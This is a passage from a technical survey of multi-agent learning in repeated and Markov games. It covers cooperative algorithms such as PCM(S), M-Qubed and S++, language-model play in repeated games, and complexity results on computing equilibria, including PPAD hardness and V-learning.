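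The guarantees of best-response payoffs don't cover many of the learners in the tournaments. A fictitious player's next move depends on everything it has seen, and a Q-learner's table reflects its whole history, so neither belongs to the bounded-memory class, however large k is. The evidence that Manipulator copes with such learners is experimental.

An opponent who knows the learner's algorithm could also design a program to exploit it. Powers and colleagues replied that this need not hurt the learner, since in many games the best way to exploit it is to cooperate. Chicken is an exception, as their own argument about safe learners shows.

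They extended the criteria to more than two players with an algorithm called PCM(S), for "partition, coordinate and monitor"; the S stands for stationary opponents. Each copy starts by playing one action for a fixed number of rounds and then another action for equally long. This identifies the copies to one another, because a stationary opponent is very unlikely to produce the same sequence by chance. The copies then:

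1. estimate the strategies of the stationary players and treat them as part of the game,
2. agree on a joint plan that maximises their total reward while giving each at least its security level, and
3. watch for anyone who departs from the plan.

If only one copy is present and all the other agents are stationary, it plays a best response. If the others are not stationary and will not coordinate, it falls back on its security strategy.

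The table shows average payoffs in self-play, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCM(S) | 0.496 | 0.675 | 0.559 |
| Q-learning | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.340 |
| WoLF | 0.389 | 0.449 | 0.292 |
| Smooth fictitious play | 0.118 | 0.254 | 0.027 |
| Minimax | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.023 |

The low scores for minimax confirm that its guarantee helps little when players can gain by cooperating. PCM(S)'s lead is harder to interpret because its copies share a signal and a procedure for agreeing on a plan, so they have solved in advance part of the problem the other learners face. A single designer could use this for a team, but independent designers would first have to adopt the same protocol.

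Matches between different algorithms test this. When two copies of PCM(S) played two copies of another algorithm, they earned the highest payoff or close to it in every game shown. A single copy facing two copies of another algorithm did less well, because it had no partner to coordinate with and often had to play safe. Across all four-player matches of 200,000 rounds, PCM(S) averaged 0.272 and GIGA-WoLF, a no-regret learner, averaged 0.230. PCM(S) kept most of this lead in matches of 5,000 rounds, averaging 0.259 against 0.223. These averages again cover only the last tenth of each match.

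For two-player games, Powers and colleagues added an initial teaching period in which the learner plays a version of Godfather. If the teaching works, the learner can return to it later instead of using its security strategy. This algorithm beat its rivals in nearly every two-player game, and its advantage was especially clear against opponents outside the target class. Teaching can work even if the teacher has never identified the opponent's learning rule, so it partly makes up for a target class that is too narrow.

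### M-Qubed and cooperation with people

Crandall and Goodrich reached cooperation with fewer separate parts. Their algorithm M-Qubed (2005), short for "max or minimax Q-learning", is a Q-learner whose state records the players' recent moves, so it can learn what follows a defection. Its Q-values start as high as the game allows. In the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, the starting value is 50, the discounted total from earning 5 in every round forever.

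M-Qubed starts with high value estimates, so it abandons a way of playing only after experience has lowered its estimated value. This gives two copies time to learn that mutual cooperation lasts and mutual exploitation doesn't. If its losses grow too large, M-Qubed falls back on the minimax strategy, which protects its long-run average payoff. The guarantee against exploitation has been proved, but the evidence for cooperation comes from experiments, mostly in self-play.

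Jacob Crandall and colleagues (2018) used people as the opponents in *Cooperating with Machines*. They first compared 25 algorithms in repeated games and selected one called S++, which did well with a wide range of partners. S++ computes a set of candidate strategies from the payoffs. Some offer a bargain and punish refusal, much as Godfather does, and others accept the partner's offers. S++ also keeps a target payoff, which starts high and moves towards what it earns, and tries candidates that could meet the target.

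S++ learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but S++ and people didn't consistently cooperate with each other, and neither did pairs of people. The researchers then let the players exchange non-binding messages that had no direct effect on payoffs. S#, the version of S++ that could send and respond to these messages, cooperated with people about as well as people did with one another.

The result supports Stone's objection that game theory leaves out much of what designers need. Messages don't change the payoffs in the formal description of a repeated game, but they made a large difference to whether a partner understood the offer. The study belongs to the prescriptive, non-cooperative agenda, with people as the target class, though its measurements of how pairs of people play are also descriptive.

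### Tournament programs and language models

Lanctot and colleagues returned to a zero-sum game in 2023, using the rock-paper-scissors programs from Billings's contests as a fixed population of opponents. Their benchmark follows the same agenda as Powers and Shoham's tournaments, but it uses a broad range of opponents in one game instead of a broad range of games. Because the population is fixed, other researchers can test a new learner against the same opponents instead of programming their own.

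The benchmark measures both average payoff and exploitability, meaning how much an opponent can win from the learner. Both are needed because players with the same average can differ in exploitability. Over 1,000 rounds, a player who always chooses paper wins 1,000 points from a program that always plays rock and loses 1,000 to one that predicts its moves. Its average against these two is 0, the same as for a player who chooses at random, but no opponent can expect to win much from the random player. The two measures correspond loosely to targeted optimality and safety, except that the benchmark's programs, rather than a formal definition, determine which opponents count.

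Lanctot and colleagues tested reinforcement learners, methods related to regret minimisation, and language models (programs trained to predict text). Several found good counter-strategies and did well against opponents they had not trained against, but they lost to the best of the old contest programs. In this game, at least, doing well against a varied population was still hard nearly two decades after the 2007 debate began to take shape.

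Language models also raise a descriptive question, because nobody designed them for repeated games. *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Elif Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested several models in ten-round, two-player games against one another, simple fixed strategies and people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in those that require coordination.

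In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-4 responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the game, even when its partner went back to cooperating. Whether that is a mistake depends on the partner. Constant defection works well against a partner that always cooperates, but not against one that plays tit-for-tat.

In a game like the one about the friends with different tastes, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite place when the other player alternated between the two. With the payoffs given earlier, they would meet half the time, so GPT-4 would average 1 and its partner 0.5. If they alternated together, each would average 1.5.

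GPT-4 coordinated better, including with people, when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This prescriptive remedy was familiar, since Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners also predicted their partner's move before choosing a reply. The models in the study were several generations old by 2026, so current systems may not share their habits.

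## What complexity theory says about general-sum Markov games, 2021 to 2026

Nash-Q and Correlated-Q may have struggled with general-sum games because of flaws in their design, or because no algorithm can solve such games efficiently. Littman came to doubt that anyone could meaningfully solve the general-sum case, but he had no proof. The example by Zinkevich and colleagues is evidence only against algorithms that derive a policy from Q-values alone. From 2021, complexity theorists showed that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can efficiently find stationary equilibria in every general-sum game. They also showed that players can efficiently learn a weaker kind of equilibrium in which policies change over time.

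### The class PPAD

Every discounted Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary Nash equilibrium. Theorists often show that a problem is hard by relating it to the class NP, but NP concerns whether a solution exists, which is already settled for these games. Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for problems like this one, where a solution always exists and the difficulty is in finding it.

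His standard example is a problem called End of the Line, which involves a huge set of numbered points, some joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. The solver receives the start of one path and a short program that gives the neighbours of any point. The task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path from the given point can't go on forever or loop back. But if the points have 100-digit binary numbers, there are about 10³⁰ of them, and following the path could take almost that many steps.

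PPAD contains every problem that one can translate into End of the Line efficiently, meaning in time polynomial in the problem's size. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD. A PPAD-hard problem that is itself in PPAD is PPAD-complete. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is PPAD-complete.

A hardness result is conditional, because nobody has proved that End of the Line has no efficient algorithm. It also concerns the worst case, so an algorithm may still solve most games quickly, or all games with a special structure. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) reviews such classes, including two-player zero-sum games and Markov potential games, where one function tracks what each player gains by changing policy.

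### Nash equilibria with many states

Matrix games are a special case of Markov games, so finding a Nash equilibrium is at least as hard in Markov games. Deng, Mguni and colleagues asked whether additional states make the problem harder in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021). A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of stationary policies, one per player, that are best responses to each other from every state. Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium in a discounted game is PPAD-complete.

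Deng and colleagues' proof uses a rule that adjusts all the players' policies at once. For each action in each state, the rule computes how much the player would gain by always taking that action there. It adds any positive gain to the action's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperator would gain 2 by defecting, so the rule raises the probability of defection from 0 to 2/3. The rule leaves the policies unchanged exactly when no player can gain, so its fixed points are the Markov perfect equilibria. They showed that small changes in the policies have a limited effect on the rule's output, so they could translate the search for an approximate fixed point into End of the Line.

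The problem is therefore very unlikely to be NP-hard, since that would imply NP equals co-NP, which few theorists believe. Deng and colleagues presented this as encouragement for work on general-sum games. But the result shows only that these games are no harder than matrix games, which have no known efficient algorithm either.

We can't infer anything about turn-based games from the comparison with matrix games, because a turn-based game with only one state is trivial. In *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022) found that the complexity of turn-based games depends on whether policies may change over time.

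| Moves | Finite horizon, policies may change at each step | Infinite horizon, stationary policies |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| In turn | Polynomial time | PPAD-complete |

The hardness proof for turn-taking games needs many players, each controlling one state, but works with a fixed discount factor. The problem becomes easy if each player receives rewards in only one state, which that player controls, and those rewards all have the same sign.

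### Coarse correlated equilibria

In matrix games, researchers can avoid the hardness of computing a Nash equilibrium by settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium. They can find one efficiently with linear programming, and the average play of no-regret learners also approaches one.

In a Markov game, imagine a referee who draws a joint action in each state according to a joint policy π. The policy is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, with error ε, if for every player i

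max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ≤ ε

Here Vᵢ is player i's expected discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it on the same scale as a single reward. π₋ᵢ is the other players' part of π. A player who deviates must ignore the referee's signals. The equilibrium is stationary if π depends only on the current state, and "perfect" if the condition holds from every state rather than on average over the starting states.

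Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, showed that this relaxation doesn't help with stationary policies. Their results hold for infinite-horizon games with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2:

- Finding a perfect stationary coarse correlated equilibrium to within some small constant error is PPAD-hard.
- Without the word "perfect", the problem is PPAD-hard if the permitted error shrinks in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of states.
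- It is also PPAD-hard for a constant error if the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture is true. This says that a certain circuit problem stays hard even if the solver may get a small fixed fraction of the gates wrong.

The referee does not help because the players take turns. Only one player has a choice in each state, so there are no simultaneous moves to correlate, and a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. In the game with the moves "keep" and "send", for example, a referee who used the same lottery at every visit to a state could only tell each player how often to send.

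Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the Nash problem is hard by building games that imitate circuits. Each wire in the circuit carries a number between 0 and 1, represented by the probability that a player takes a particular action in a particular state. The circuit's gates perform operations such as adding or comparing two numbers, and small groups of states, with suitable rewards, force the probabilities to obey these gates in any equilibrium. The circuit can contain loops, so one can't work through it from inputs to outputs. Any equilibrium gives consistent values for the whole circuit, and finding such values is PPAD-hard.

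Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, simplified the proof and showed that, with rewards between 0 and 1, finding a stationary Nash equilibrium in two-player turn-taking games is PPAD-hard for any error below about 0.0006. This leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve an error of, say, 0.01. They also constructed three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, so no program can write it exactly as fractions.

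The original result used turn-taking games, which left open the possibility that coarse correlated equilibria are easier to find when correlation matters. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) closes much of that gap. It proves that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete in two-player games where both players affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions, even with two actions each and a fixed discount factor. For the non-perfect version with a constant error, the proof again needs the PCP for PPAD conjecture. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a survey from October 2026, still states the original result with that condition.

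The zero-sum case is easier, but Hansen and Nie note that the exact complexity of finding optimal stationary strategies in two-player zero-sum Markov games remains open. Value iteration slows down as the discount factor approaches 1, and at 0.999 it needs about 4,600 rounds to reduce an error from 1 to below 0.01.

### Why changing policies make it easier

A stationary policy is hard to find because it has to be right for a future in which the players follow that same policy. If the policy may differ from step to step, one can work backwards from a cutoff. With a discount factor of 1/2, the rewards after the seventh step carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so a seven-step plan is enough to keep the error to about that size.

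At the seventh and last step, each state is an ordinary matrix game, and linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium for it. The resulting payoffs become the next-state values at the sixth step, and so on back to the first. If a step has several equilibria, any of them works, because the algorithm fixes the plan for later steps before it computes the earlier ones. As with the cyclic equilibria of Zinkevich and colleagues, players must keep track of time to follow the plan.

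### V-learning

Working backwards in this way requires full knowledge of the game. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gave an algorithm for players who must learn the rewards and transitions as they play. The algorithm also doesn't need a table like minimax-Q's, which has an entry for every joint action in every state. With ten players and ten actions each, such a table would have ten billion entries per state.

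The game runs in episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. For each state s and step h, a player stores a value V, a count of visits and a policy for its own actions. All values start at the highest possible total, H + 1 − h. At each step, the player

1. draws an action from its policy for s and h, and observes its own reward r and the next state s′,
2. adds 1 to the visit count t and sets the learning rate to α = (H + 1)/(H + t),
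3. updates the value to (1 − α)V + α(r + V′ + β), where V′ is the stored value of s′ at the next step and β is an exploration bonus that shrinks with further visits, and caps the result at H + 1 − h, and
4. reports a loss of (H − r − V′)/H for the chosen action to a "bandit" algorithm, which returns a new policy for s and h.

Suppose the player is at the third of five steps and is visiting the state for the fourth time, so α is 2/3. If the old value is 2.4, the reward 1, the next value 0.8 and the bonus 0.3, the new value is 1/3 × 2.4 + 2/3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 2.2. The bandit algorithm receives a loss of (5 − 1 − 0.8)/5 = 0.64.

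A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a set of actions and receives only the loss of the action it chose. The kind used here keeps regret low even if an adversary sets the losses. It therefore still works when the losses change as the other players learn, a case that Q-learning's convergence proof doesn't cover. Each player compares only its own actions and doesn't have to try them against every combination of the others' actions. The number of episodes needed therefore depends on A, the size of the largest single action set, instead of the product of the sizes of all the sets.

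The final policy is a mixture of the policies the player used during training. To use it, the player picks a past episode at random. In each state, it randomly picks a visit to that state from before the chosen episode, plays the policy it had at that visit, and uses that visit's episode as the chosen episode for the next state. In a general-sum game, all players must use the same random seed so that they replay policies from the same moments, and the result is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can use separate seeds, and their policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

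The table gives the number of episodes needed for an error of ε in total reward, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Two-player zero-sum | General-sum, any number of players |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | H⁵SA/ε² | PPAD-complete, even for matrix games |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | H⁵SA/ε² | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Correlated equilibrium | H⁵SA²/ε² | H⁵SA²/ε² |

The zero-sum and general-sum guarantees take the same resources to obtain but differ in practical value. A zero-sum player can use its policy alone and is still guaranteed nearly the minimax value, while a general-sum player has only one part of a joint plan, which doesn't carry that guarantee when used alone.

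V-learning's advantage also depends on the size of the game. For a game as large as Littman's soccer, with 760 states and five actions per player, episodes of ten steps and an error of 0.1, its bound is 38 billion episodes. An earlier method that learns about joint actions needs H³SA₁A₂/ε², which is 1.9 billion. By these bounds, V-learning needs fewer episodes in a two-player game only when each player has more than H² actions, here 100. With many players, the earlier method's bound grows with the product of their numbers of actions, which soon outweighs every other factor. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a later algorithm, Q-FTRL, which needs a number of samples that grows with the sum of the players' numbers of actions. It matches the theoretical minimum for two-player zero-sum games, but a gap remains for general-sum games.

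V-learning's mixture depends on the states visited earlier in the episode. Daskalakis and colleagues designed SPoCMAR, which learns a coarse correlated equilibrium that depends only on the current state and the step number. It trains the last step first, so the later values stay fixed while the players learn the earlier steps. It also treats rarely visited states as highly rewarding, as R-max does, and stores policies that reach each known state. For discounted games it needs on the order of S³A/((1 − γ)¹⁰ε³) episodes. This is polynomial, but at a discount factor of 0.9 the (1 − γ)¹⁰ term alone multiplies the number of episodes by ten billion. The players also need shared random numbers during training, whereas V-learning needs them only afterwards.

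### Learners who share nothing

V-learning does not guarantee how well the players do while they learn. If independent learners had no regret in a Markov game, their average play would be a coarse correlated equilibrium, as in matrix games. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) shows that achieving no regret with independent learners is PPAD-hard, even with a finite horizon. The proof turns any efficient learner of this kind into a program that finds Nash equilibria of matrix games.

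In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) worked out how much slower such learning has to be. Their players share no random numbers and do not observe one another's policies or losses. If each player learns the exact Q-values of its own actions after every episode, the error after T episodes of H steps is on the order of T^(−3/(3H+1)). With ten steps per episode, halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under V-learning's bound.

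In discounted games, the number of steps that matter grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The total running time is then quasi-polynomial, more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved that if End of the Line takes nearly exponential time, an assumption called "ETH for PPAD", no polynomial-time algorithm can find an equilibrium that is a mixture of a polynomial number of independent policies. Such learners could produce only mixtures of this kind in polynomial time.

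In *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, D'Andrea and Light (2026) asked what ordinary independent learners do approach, since one shouldn't expect them to reach a stationary equilibrium. Their answer is the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over states and sets of stationary policies. Under this distribution, a player who sees the state, but not which policies were drawn, can't gain by fixing a different action for the current step and then returning to the drawn policies.

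Under mild conditions, two standard kinds of learner approach this set in every finite discounted game. For one of them, the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so halving the gap takes at most about eight times as many episodes. However, the equilibrium is weaker, because its condition covers only changes to the current action, not lasting changes of policy.

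### A result about equilibria, not about an agent's next move

Most of these theorems belong to the computational agenda, because they establish how much work it takes to find an equilibrium. D'Andrea and Light come closer to the descriptive agenda, though they study learning programs instead of people. A designer who controls all the agents could use V-learning for the cooperative agenda, since it needs little communication, but a coarse correlated equilibrium can be a poor outcome. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only such equilibrium is for both players to defect.

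The theorems do not settle the main question for a single agent among strangers, which is how it should act. The two friends with different tastes average 1.5 each when they share a coin, but if each follows the same plan with a separate coin, they meet only half the time and average 0.75. Neither friend can work out from the equilibrium what to do if the other cannot see the shared coin or prefers a different equilibrium.

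Achieving low regret against arbitrary opponents is also intractable in Markov games. Yorulmaz and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, when opponents may behave adversarially, it requires an infeasible amount of both computation and experience. An agent can still secure its minimax value, as R-max does, but in the friends' game that value is only 2/3.
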